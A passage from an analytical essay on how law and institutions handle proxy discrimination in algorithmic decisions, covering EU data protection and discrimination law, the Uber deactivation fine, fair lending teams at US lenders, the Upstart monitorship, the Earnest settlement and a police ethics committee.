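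Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the source data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards. For example, a bank that estimated applicants' risk of depression from their purchases would have to defend its use of shopping records, the relevance of depression to lending, and the model's accuracy.

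Answering the questions about acceptability amounts to judging appropriateness, so the proposal would suit flagged proxy uses unusually well. But it assumes that the company knows it has made an inference. A company whose model never labels anyone "depressed" could escape the duty unless someone had looked for proxies first. The company would also be the first to judge its own conduct, so the proposal's effect would depend heavily on how often people or regulators challenged those judgments.

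The *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would not create such a right. A leaked draft would have limited most of the special categories to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly. This would have undone much of the 2022 ruling, but the Commission dropped it before publication. The published version would add an exception for sensitive data that remain in AI systems despite efforts to avoid collecting them. If removing the data took disproportionate effort, the company would have to prevent the system from disclosing them or using them to produce outputs. This is close to a restriction on use, but it applies to data left in a system and would not require anyone to look for proxies.

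The organisation that controls the data makes the first decision. A national data protection authority can overrule it, and a court can overrule the authority. National courts refer disputed points of European law to the Court of Justice, as a Lithuanian court did in the case about the published declarations.

### Why European discrimination tests depend on context

European discrimination law, like the effects test, is concerned with disadvantage. Under the racial equality directive, for instance, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary". Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation must prove there was none.

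The *CHEZ* case (2015) shows how this works when the district where people live is a proxy for ethnicity. A Bulgarian electricity company put its meters six or seven metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read, but at about 1.7 metres in other districts. The company said it was preventing tampering. The Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin. If not, it could still be indirect discrimination, and the Bulgarian court had to consider whether there were less burdensome ways to protect the meters.

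For insurance, the Commission has come close to writing a rule about proxies. After the Court of Justice ended the use of sex in setting premiums, the Commission's guidelines allowed insurers to keep using factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". An insurer may charge more for powerful engines even if more men drive them, because powerful engines carry more risk whoever drives. The definition of a proxy that Sharma attributes to the Federal Reserve includes a similar exception.

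Most European rules are less specific than that. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue that no one can turn European discrimination law into a fixed calculation. Judges decide case by case which group has suffered, whom to compare it with, how large a difference counts and what evidence is good enough. The Court of Justice has never set constant thresholds, and Wachter and colleagues find this flexibility useful because it lets the law adapt to circumstances and social change.

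The British case of *Seymour-Smith* illustrates what a calculation would have to capture. Employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, and 77.4% of men met this condition in 1985 compared with 68.9% of women. The Court of Justice said in 1999 that these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women than men met the condition. It added that a smaller difference could be enough if it persisted for a long time. When the case returned to Britain, most of the judges in the House of Lords found that the persistent gap was large enough but held that the government had justified the rule.

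Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for hiring, a group's success rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the most successful group's. By that test there would have been nothing to investigate, because 68.9 is 89% of 77.4.

Wachter and colleagues still see a use for statistics, because they worry that victims of automated discrimination may never notice it, since people can't easily see how a system treats others. They therefore want companies to report a standard measure, *conditional demographic disparity*, as evidence for judges. The measure first compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of those accepted. It then repeats the comparison within subgroups, such as the applicants to each university department, and averages the results, weighted by subgroup size.

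In the earlier invented admissions example, women made up 60% of rejected applicants but 35% of those admitted, a disparity of 25 percentage points. Within each department the two shares were equal, so the conditional disparity is zero. The statistic gives a judge both figures, but the judge still has to decide whether department choice is a legitimate explanation.

The argument is convincing about verdicts but less so about automated screening. An organisation could still set a threshold to decide which models need a closer look, as long as nobody treated a model below the threshold as lawful. The organisation is again the first to apply the legal test. Equality bodies can help people complain, and in some countries can rule on complaints, but the courts make the final decision.

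### Decisions about one person

Other rules cover case review and determine when a person has to take part in an automated decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, permitted by law or made with explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

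An automated decision still falls under Article 22 if a person merely signs off on it at the end. European regulators' guidance requires meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Review by a bank employee may therefore not be enough if the score has already determined the outcome.

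The largest penalty under Article 22 came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for how it had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems suspended drivers automatically over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and removed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions.

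*Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, explains that Uber's driver deactivations counted as automated decisions because human intervention was completely absent. Uber has appealed the Dutch regulator's decision. It says its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

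On that reasoning, Uber could have avoided the violation by having a competent person review each deactivation. The reviewer would have checked whether the driver's ratings were that low or whether the evidence of fraud was good. But if passengers gave lower ratings to drivers with foreign accents, the ratings could be a proxy for ethnic origin, and every deactivation could still look correct to a reviewer who saw only that driver's file.

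Britain, California and the EU's AI Act each draw the line somewhat differently:

| Rule | Decisions or systems covered | Role of the person | Who can overrule the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Intervene on request, with the power to change the result | Data protection authorities, then courts |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement" | Intervene on request | The information regulator, then tribunals and courts |
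| California's rules on automated decisions | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions on lending, housing, education, work or healthcare | Interpret the output, weigh it with other relevant information and be able to change the decision | California's privacy agency or attorney general, then courts |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems, such as those for credit scoring and hiring | Understand the system's limits, avoid over-relying on it, and override or stop it | National market surveillance authorities, then courts |

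Since February 2026, British rules have allowed most solely automated decisions as long as the company informs people and lets them contest the result, so companies no longer need one of the exceptions in the European version. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use special categories of data. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

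A lender may therefore need to know whether its model has inferred something about health before it can tell which British rule applies. The European version similarly restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data. Of the rules on case review, these come closest to addressing proxy use, but neither requires the lender to search its model for inferences that nobody has noticed.

Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions must comply with California's rules by 1 January 2027. They must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer. The rules do not apply if a person with the knowledge and authority described in the table makes the decision. Advertising does not count as a significant decision, so the rules would not cover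 Target's coupons. California's privacy law also exempts much of the financial data that banks hold.

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems even when a person makes the final decision. The duty starts with the company that develops the system, which must build it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus moves the date to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring.

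The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would also amend Article 22 to let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

### The gap at the design stage

Suppose a bank's model uses late-night purchases as a proxy for depression. A trained loan officer reads every refused application, compares the score with the applicant's income and debts, and sometimes approves the loan. This review can satisfy the requirements for human involvement while the model keeps using the proxy. The officer may correct some bad decisions, but nobody has asked whether the bank should use signs of depression at all.

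Some duties apply before a system makes any decisions. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, including extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions. California requires a risk assessment for the automated decisions in the table. The business must describe the technology's logic, including its assumptions and limits, and weigh the benefits against the harms. The rules list discrimination as one harm the business may consider. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to reduce them.

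None of these duties requires a company to measure association and influence inside the model, or to name a person who must accept or reject each proxy use, although a company could satisfy any of them by searching for proxies and having someone rule on the results. Examining only the training data might miss proxies that appear once a model has been built, as in the census experiment.

Discrimination law can make a company liable for a proxy use it never examined, which gives the company a reason to check for one. American lenders have had less reason to check since July 2026, at least outside housing and the states with their own effects tests. Their liability now depends on intent, and a lender that has not checked is unlikely to have intended a proxy use that a check would have found.

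## Who decides inside a company?

Lenders that do look for proxies usually give the job to a fair lending team, which is responsible for making sure the company doesn't discriminate. *The Fair Lending Model*, the interview study mentioned earlier, is the first empirical account of how these teams work and what happens to their advice.

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people for up to an hour each. Ten were engineers, eight worked for outside firms such as vendors, seven were lawyers and six were regulators. The other four belonged to two of these groups. The interviewees came from dozens of organisations, and the researchers found them by approaching more than 100 people through their own contacts and referrals.

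The sample isn't representative. It includes nobody from a smaller lender or a state regulator, and people whose work is legally sensitive may have described it more favourably than it deserves. The researchers relied on interviews and did not inspect lenders' models or files, so the study is better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is. The interviews took place before the CFPB's 2026 rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B, and most of the procedures below assume that federal examiners will ask about unequal outcomes.

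### From risk rating to memo

Suppose a bank has built a model that decides who gets a personal loan. Staff first give it a risk rating, which determines how thoroughly they will test it. The rating depends largely on how directly the model affects customers. A model that approves or prices loans gets the most thorough tests, whereas one that forecasts call-centre staffing would get few or none.

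Staff then review the model's variables, mainly to prevent disparate treatment. Someone reads the list and judges, without statistics, whether any variable is a protected characteristic or an obvious proxy for one, and whether each has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. Analysts also measure how strongly the variables correlate with protected characteristics. They usually have to use estimates of race based on names and addresses.

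A former regulator told the researchers that lenders often sort variables into red, yellow and green lists. Models may not use red variables, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. For example, a bank might put first names on the red list, the applicant's type of phone on the yellow list and missed payments on the green list.

These lists are the closest thing in the study to rulings on proxies. Like the rulings in Datta and colleagues' case studies, they are based on association and relevance. But staff rule on each variable, not on how a particular model uses it. A model could combine several green variables into a proxy, much as the census model combined age, sex and capital losses, and nobody would have to approve the combination.

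Lenders also test the outcomes of high-risk models. The invented lender in the last section approved 60% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an *adverse impact ratio* of 0.70, where 1 would mean equal rates. Some lenders instead compare the groups' average scores, or estimate how many percentage points group membership adds to or subtracts from an applicant's chance of approval. They look for gaps that are both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice, but disagree about how large that is.

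One lawyer's institution used a different test. It compared the model's predictions with each group's past default rate, and considered the model low-risk if the predictions did not widen the historical difference. Suppose 8% of Black borrowers and 5% of White borrowers defaulted in the past. A model that predicted 8% and 5% would pass, however large the gap in approvals. The test shows that a passing model doesn't overstate the difference in risk. But some of the past defaults may have happened because Black borrowers got worse terms, and a lender that uses only this test won't find out whether another model could predict defaults as well with a smaller gap in approvals.

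According to one engineer, lenders mostly tested credit models for gaps by race and sex, although the law protects several other characteristics. They had little interest in working out how to test for the others because regulators seemed satisfied. A proxy for religion could easily go unnoticed in such a company.

If the gap is large enough, staff look for a less discriminatory alternative. Most interviewees described *drop-one analysis*, in which staff remove one variable, retrain the model, measure the gap again, then put the variable back and remove the next. A model with 40 variables yields 40 alternatives. The method works if one variable is responsible for the gap, but in a complex model other variables can substitute for the one removed, as they did in the census experiment. One interviewee called drop-one "an old school method" that no longer works, but the former regulator said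 most companies went no further.

A few lenders did much more, building thousands of candidate models with different designs and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

When the bank wants to launch a model despite a disparate impact, staff often prepare a memo or slide deck to justify the decision to regulators. One interviewee said the document would describe the model, its variables, its performance and the test results, as well as any viable alternatives staff had found and why the bank rejected them.

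### Who has the last word

The fair lending team advises the bank but doesn't decide whether to launch the model. One engineer called it a "legal advisor" that an executive may ignore. Company policy lets the executive conclude that a less discriminatory model isn't worth the cost, in which case the business accepts the legal risk of keeping the original. Several other interviewees described the same arrangement. A lawyer who had worked on one of these teams didn't think anyone expected lenders to make unprofitable decisions.

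Deciding whether to accept a legal risk is different from deciding whether a use is appropriate. Suppose that switching models would cost a bank $2 million in profit, and that its lawyers see a 10% chance of a $10 million penalty if it keeps the original model. The expected penalty is $1 million, so an executive who only compares costs will keep the model, even if everyone agrees that it treats Black applicants unfairly. At a 30% chance, the expected penalty would be $3 million and the same executive would switch, though the reviewers' reasons could be the same in both cases.

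One argument for letting executives decide is that they are responsible for the whole business, and a team that never faces the consequences of blocking a model might block too many. But executives also benefit when a profitable model launches. A co-author of the study writes in *(Un)supervised*, an Elicitation newsletter article, that the incentives of the teams doing the testing aren't directly tied to a model's release. Letting executives decide therefore gives the least power to the people with the least stake in the decision.

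Fair lending staff make up for this with persuasion. One lawyer's team would cite each new settlement between a regulator and another lender as a reason to raise their own company's standards. The lawyer also described asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing.

This complicates a 2017 suggestion by Datta and colleagues that the appropriateness judgment "might fall on" privacy compliance teams, which in large companies include experts in law, ethics and technology. Fair lending teams are a reasonable test of that idea, since reviewing variables and models is already their job. But Datta and colleagues assumed that someone repairs every use the oracle rejects, whereas at a lender an adverse finding may lead only to a negotiation.

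Giving the compliance team a veto would bring practice closer to the theory, but it would also make the earlier choices more contentious. An executive who could no longer overrule the team might press for higher thresholds, a shorter list of protected information types or a lower risk rating for the model, so that fewer uses are flagged for the team to veto.

### How much accuracy a fairer model may lose

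The business side also decides what counts as a viable alternative. The old business need test left it unclear whether a fairer but slightly less profitable model, like the invented lender's second one, served the lender "as well". One interviewee who advised lenders called this question "the source of half of my misery in life". A lender's model performance staff debate it with the fair lending staff, nearly always without a fixed rule.

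Some lenders accept no loss of performance. The former regulator had come across several of these "0 change" companies, which cited their interest in profit.

Another interviewee recalled modellers who argued that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. The AUC, a common measure of model performance, is the probability that a model ranks a random borrower who defaults as riskier than a random borrower who repays. A drop of 0.000001 means the model ranks one more pair in every million incorrectly. Testing the same model on another sample of borrowers would almost certainly change the AUC by more than that.

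Lenders tolerate much larger losses when nobody intends them. Models become less accurate as borrowers and the economy change (*drift*), and lenders retrain them only once the loss reaches a certain size. One interviewee mentioned losses of 2.5% and 5%, and asked why a lender that accepts them could not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

The same person described modellers who started with a KS of 0.50 and refused to consider anything lower. KS measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a model's scores separate people who default from people who don't. If the percentages refer to the original score, a lender with the 5% limit would keep using its model until the KS fell to 0.475, but its modellers might reject an alternative that started at 0.49.

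The modellers can reasonably reply that a lender puts up with drift because retraining costs money, whereas it would be choosing the weaker model deliberately. The weaker model would also drift, and would probably reach the limit sooner. So the loss matters, but it's hard to argue that any loss at all rules out an alternative when the lender's own policy allows a bigger one without requiring action.

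Lenders didn't agree on how to measure the loss. Some used AUC or KS, some used plain accuracy, and others forecast the dollars they would lose. Two models can make the same number of mistakes but cost a lender very different amounts of money, for instance if one model's mistakes are on larger loans. A lender that hasn't chosen a measure in advance can pick the one that makes the alternative look worst.

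Several interviewees wanted regulators to set an acceptable loss. This would help staff at the "0 change" companies. But it could hinder staff at lenders that already allow 1% or 2%, if the official figure were lower and those lenders treated it as the most they could be asked to accept.

### Builders who can't see the results

Many lenders separate the people who build models from those who test them for bias. Only the testers may use data on race and other protected characteristics. At some lenders, the builders can't see the test results either.

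The separation protects the lender against claims of disparate treatment. A builder without racial data can't put race into a model, and would find it harder to choose a variable for its correlation with race. The 2026 rule may have made this protection more valuable by tying liability to intent, since builders who don't know that a variable is linked to race won't write emails about the link that could be used as evidence of intent. The separation also gives the testers some independence from the builders whose work they check.

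But it makes problems harder to fix. One engineer said that when a model failed the disparate impact analysis, its builders would be told to change it but not shown the analysis, so they didn't know what to change. At the invented bank, the builders might remove postcodes when most of the gap came from length of employment, send the model back, and learn only that it had failed again. Another engineer wanted data scientists to think about fairness while building models, but couldn't persuade the company to allow it and gave this as one reason for leaving.

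Proxy detection would have the same difficulty. A tester who passes on a witness by telling a builder that "this branch is a proxy for race" reveals the kind of information that the separation is supposed to keep from builders. The testers could run an automated repair themselves, but they would then be partly responsible for a model they were supposed to check independently.

Some lenders have begun to relax the separation. At some, the same team builds the best-performing model it can, "draws a line", and only then analyses the model's effects on different groups. One lawyer's institution gives builders a tool that estimates a model's bias without showing them anyone's race or ethnicity. The institution limits how often they can use the tool, because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could deduce the demographic information.

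Suppose the tool reports a racial gap of 18 percentage points. A builder removes postcodes and the gap falls to 11. The builder then restores postcodes and removes length of employment, and the gap is 18 again. From these two extra runs, the builder learns that postcodes account for much of the gap and length of employment for little or none. After enough runs, the builder could rank every variable and use the ranking to shrink the gap, or to find a good proxy for race. A search for a less discriminatory model needs the same information, so limiting runs would also limit that search.

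Another lender set a different limit. It measured the gap in each candidate model and used the result to guide its search for better ones. Its lawyers approved this because the demographic data was used only to compare the candidates and never went into the models themselves. Black and colleagues think that lenders overestimate the legal risk of using such data to reduce bias, though they leave the legal argument to other scholars. Even if lenders are right about the risk, their caution makes bias harder to address, since most interviewees thought that lenders would need newer methods to deal with it in complex models.

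### What examinations achieved

One can read the study as evidence that regulation works. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a unit dedicated to this work, and almost all described required procedures for testing models. Many credited examinations, in which regulators inspect a lender's practices whether or not they suspect a violation. One lawyer said that the company documented its searches for alternatives mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination, and worried less about lawsuits. Without the legal risk, the lawyer added, "we wouldn't even do this review". An interviewee who knew the insurance industry hadn't seen regular bias testing there and didn't expect any unless the law required it.

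Research on technology companies suggests what can happen without that pressure. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila, 2023) studied workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development, and found that companies' policies often did not match what their teams did. Product launches took priority, and ethics was hard to express in the metrics companies rewarded. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships these employees depended on. Raising a concern could be personally risky, especially for workers from marginalised backgrounds. Fair lending staff also have to persuade colleagues, but their review is a fixed step in the process and they have been able to point to an examiner.

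Other companies leave much of the work to people with other jobs. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, examined product managers who work with generative AI. These managers can take some steps without a formal incentive, such as organising a review within their team, but the study describes them as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior leaders and have no independent ethical authority. Some professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that departments didn't want to be responsible for AI compliance and thought another department should handle it, whereas lenders have settled who is responsible.

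On a less flattering reading, the lending study shows that much of the work produces paperwork. One interviewee said that many institutions wanted to show the regulator "a credible performance" of searching for alternatives, and that this was very different from wanting to find one. Another's company often skipped statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could defend those models as common practice. Elicitation adds that having a fair lending team did not necessarily change which models a company launched.

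These readings are compatible, because one concerns whether lenders test their models and the other concerns what they do with the results. The evidence that examinations led to testing is fairly good, because it comes from people in different roles who had little reason to flatter regulators. But lenders also differ from technology companies in other ways, such as their long experience with scoring models. The evidence on what lenders do with the results is much weaker. The study doesn't measure how often lenders adopted a fairer model, and Elicitation acknowledges that nobody knows how much discrimination there would have been without the examinations.

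Regulators' reluctance to prescribe methods also had mixed effects, leaving one lender free to search through many alternative models and another free to skip the tests.

Even a defensive memo can be useful, because the company has to write down which alternatives it found and why it rejected them. A regulator can then dispute those reasons. If the company claims an alternative would have cost too much, for instance, an examiner can ask for the calculation.

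### After the examiners stop asking

Federal examiners have largely stopped reading this material. In July 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that its examiners would no longer request or review a bank's internal analysis of disparate impact. The OCC's *Fair Lending* (2025) says examiners will still look for disparate treatment. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, adopted the same limit in August, according to regreport.info's *FDIC removes references to ‘disparate impact’* (2025). Cooley's *OCC to Halt Fair Lending Exams* describes an email that reportedly paused the OCC's fair lending examinations altogether.

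If the interviewees were right about what motivated their companies, lenders should now test less, but most forecasts are more optimistic. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* expects many lenders to keep their programmes, because the time limit for claims is five years and a future administration could review their conduct. Mark Wuchte of the advisory firm Baker Tilly told Bank Director that some banks might test less rigorously but most would probably continue, partly because of the states. In July 2025, for example, the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general that included disparate impact. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) also advises lenders not to scrap their tests immediately.

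None of these sources measured what lenders have done since the change, and advisory and law firms benefit when clients keep paying for compliance. The five-year argument is plausible for a company that plans that far ahead, but it may not persuade an executive who expects to have left by then. A lender could also keep its team and procedures but become more willing to overrule them, which would be hard to see from outside.

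The staff who defend model performance have lost some outside support as well. In April 2026, the federal banking regulators replaced their guidance on how large banks should manage the risk of faulty models, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The FDIC said that supervisors would not criticize banks for not following the new version, according to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). But these staff probably still have the advantage in arguments over accuracy, since executives have a commercial reason to care about defaults whatever the regulators say.

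In November 2026, the advocacy group Better Markets complained that the OCC's new framework for AI leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group also objected that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for their bank's risks. Stating that principle would make it harder for an executive who had overruled a fair lending team to blame the model, though it wouldn't give the team any more power.

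## Who can decide from outside the company?

Outsiders don't depend on a company's executives for their jobs, but they may be unable to examine the company's models or require changes to them. The table compares four kinds of outside decision-maker, with an example of each.

| Outside decider | What they can see | What they can order | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent monitor: a law firm at the lender Upstart | The model's variables, predictions and test data, in confidence | Nothing, only recommend | The company and two advocacy groups, under an agreement |
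| Public enforcer: the Massachusetts attorney general | Internal documents and messages | Payments and changes, by settlement or through a court | Voters and the courts |
| Ethics committee: the one advising West Midlands Police in England | What the force presents to it | Nothing, only advise | The elected official who oversees the force |
| The person concerned: a ChatGPT user | Mostly the effect on their own account | A correction in their own case | Nobody |

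### A monitor at Upstart

Upstart, the lending marketplace where Nirek Sharma works, assesses and prices loans for partner banks. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes on a $30,000 loan for an imaginary 24-year-old, changing only the university. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that about half of the differences came from changes in its model and in the credit report used for the quotes. The group disputed this explanation.

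Upstart had sorted about 2,700 schools into eight groups, mainly by the average admission-test scores of incoming students, and its model considered a school's group rather than the individual school. More than 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half. After advocates and senators complained, Upstart dropped the test scores and grouped schools by their graduates' incomes, according to *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of four reports by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax.

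Upstart also adjusted the incomes for schools where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group, so a school where 79% of students were Black got no adjustment. Suppose graduates of these minority-serving schools earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other schools earn $50,000. A minority-serving school whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above the average for its group, so the model treats it like a school outside the group whose graduates earn $55,000.

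In December 2020, Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm and its technical partners tested the revised model. Relman Colfax acknowledged that they did not try to measure what difference the revisions had made, so their results can't show whether the old groups of schools had acted as a proxy for race.

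The monitor tested for proxies by trying to predict protected characteristics from the input variables of Upstart's model. No variable stood out as a strong predictor of race, national origin or sex, but the variables did help predict age. On the F1 score, which measures prediction on a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.557 at identifying borrowers aged 62 or over, compared with 0.062 for guessing. One of the variables that revealed age was the year of an applicant's most recent degree.

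To find out whether these variables did anything besides reveal age, the monitor retrained the model separately on borrowers under 62 and on those 62 or over. Within either group, a variable can't improve predictions by showing which side of 62 a borrower is on. Removing the revealing variables still made at least one of the models slightly worse, so the monitor concluded that the variables were not acting solely as proxies for being 62 or over. They could still have helped by separating 25-year-olds from 50-year-olds. The monitor nevertheless recommended that Upstart blur the graduation year further, because people might see it as a proxy for age.

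These tests covered individual inputs. Relman Colfax concedes in its final report (2024) that a model can combine inputs internally into something that tracks a protected group, and that the tests would not detect this. Datta and colleagues' software searches for such combinations. So even a monitor with unusual access did not produce a witness that someone could accept or reject.

The monitor also compared approval rates across racial groups, using race estimated from names and addresses. It looked for a less discriminatory alternative if a group's approval rate was below 90% of the comparison group's. Only Black applicants' rate was that low, so the monitor retrained the model with different variables and settings to look for an alternative.

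Relman Colfax's third report (2022) concentrates on two of the results, Model 2 and Model 4. The monitor measured their accuracy with a confidential error score that Upstart uses, where lower is better. The existing model's average score had a standard error of 10 points, so another set of test samples would probably give an average within 10 points of it. The monitor therefore treated an alternative as good enough if its error was no more than 10 points higher than the existing model's.

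| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Within the monitor's limit | Yes | No |

Both models reduced the racial gap, and Model 4 would have brought every tested group's approval rate to at least 90% of the comparison group's. The profit estimates assume that the existing model predicts perfectly, which the monitor knew to be false. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor could recommend only a method for testing later versions. The CFPB, by contrast, had required Upstart to report significant changes before making them.

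Upstart and the monitor reached an impasse. Upstart rejected the monitor's 10-point limit and preferred to run both models on the same samples and check whether one was consistently better. In an invented example, the existing model has errors of 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 on five samples, and the alternative is always 5 points worse. Upstart would count this as a real loss of accuracy. The monitor would reply that 5 points is less than the uncertainty in the existing model's average error, about 7 points here.

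Upstart's method is better at showing that a difference exists, but the monitor was asking whether the difference matters. In one experiment, a less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used to train it, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This supports the monitor's position only weakly, because the monitor had used some later data to choose the model's variables.

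Upstart argued that its investors were especially sensitive to accuracy. The monitor admitted that a court might side with the company, but warned that a strict standard would rarely allow a fairer model to be adopted and could turn testing into "window-dressing". Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, but the two sides never agreed on this one, and the monitorship ended in March 2024. The monitor's main leverage was the risk that a court would find a disparate impact, and the 2026 change to Regulation B has weakened that leverage for most consumer loans.

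A monitor can also use publicity, but it can't control how others describe its work. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), an Upstart executive said the monitor had confirmed that the model caused no pricing disparities and included no variables that "implicate race, national origin, sex, or age". The monitor had found pricing gaps, though they were too small to meet its threshold, and variables that predicted age well. Readers of the public reports couldn't check much more, because the monitor had removed many figures to protect Upstart's trade secrets.

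### A settlement with Earnest

An enforcer can attach consequences to its conclusions. The Massachusetts attorney general's July 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest partly concerned another variable based on applicants' schools, the *cohort default rate*. This is the average rate at which a school's students default on their loans, and the US Department of Education publishes it. A borrower who had never missed a payment could get a worse score because other people from the same school had defaulted.

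The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants for student loan refinancing more often than White applicants. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The document doesn't report the size of the gap or whether another variable would have predicted default as well. It is much better evidence of what an enforcer can obtain in a settlement than of how the proxy worked.

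The attorney general's investigators could read internal messages in which staff discussed underwriters' biases. They could also compare Earnest's policies with its conduct. One policy required staff to certify that any new lending criterion complied with fair lending rules, but the compliance officer had never received a certificate. According to the attorney general, Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact.

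The investigators also found that when employees refused a loan, they chose the official reasons from a menu, and some versions of the menu left out educational variables that the model used. An applicant who scored low because of their school could have received a different explanation. They could hardly have discovered this, so they would not have known what to contest.

Besides paying the $2.5 million, Earnest agreed to several changes:

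- It may not use the cohort default rate or a school's rank in any current or future model.
- It may no longer automatically reject applicants who are neither citizens nor green card holders.
- It must create an algorithmic oversight team with a named chairperson, and let employees report concerns to the team without reprisal.
- It must test its lending models every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee.
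- It must keep an inventory of its models, including their training data, settings and test results.
- It must review its compliance, correct any problems and then report to the attorney general annually for three years. The attorney general can also request the underlying data.

These duties make it easier for someone to examine Earnest's next model. But they don't specify how large a gap is acceptable or how much accuracy Earnest must give up to reduce one, so they leave open the question that divided Upstart and its monitor. The ban on two variables is clearer, but it would not stop Earnest from using the average income of a school's graduates, as Upstart does. The annual tests would have to catch any harm from that.

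The case also took a long time. The settlement came almost eight years after Earnest stopped using the default rate in September 2017. New York's attorney general had compared such variables to redlining in 2007, and the FDIC had forbidden another student lender, Sallie Mae, to use them in 2014.

### A committee advising the police

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, brings its data projects to an ethics committee before using them. Under the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), the committee independently advises the chief constable and the commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force. It has no budget or powers of its own, and its members include lawyers, computer scientists, philosophers and lay people.

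*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the committee's influence. It draws on 26 interviews and a review of the committee's documents. Marion Oswald chairs the committee, so the evaluation was not independent, but it quotes critics as well as supporters.

One of the committee's main projects was a model that predicts which offenders will go on to commit more harmful crimes. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Notes of meeting held Wednesday 24 July 2019* (2019), members asked about sources of bias other than ethnicity, the effect of stop-and-search records, and the risk that officers would defer to the model. The police data scientist said the team had found no problematic proxies but accepted that the results needed further exploration.

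The committee also asked whether the model's features could be a "back door" to ethnicity. The team tried to predict ethnicity from the features and failed. An interviewee overstated this result by calling it proof that nobody could do it, since another statistical method might have succeeded. Still, the committee's question led the team to run the kind of test that a proxy review needs.

It also led the police to remove from the model's data records of stops in which officers had found nothing, because even accurate records reflect whom officers choose to stop. One police interviewee said that removing data to prevent bias had not made the model less accurate.

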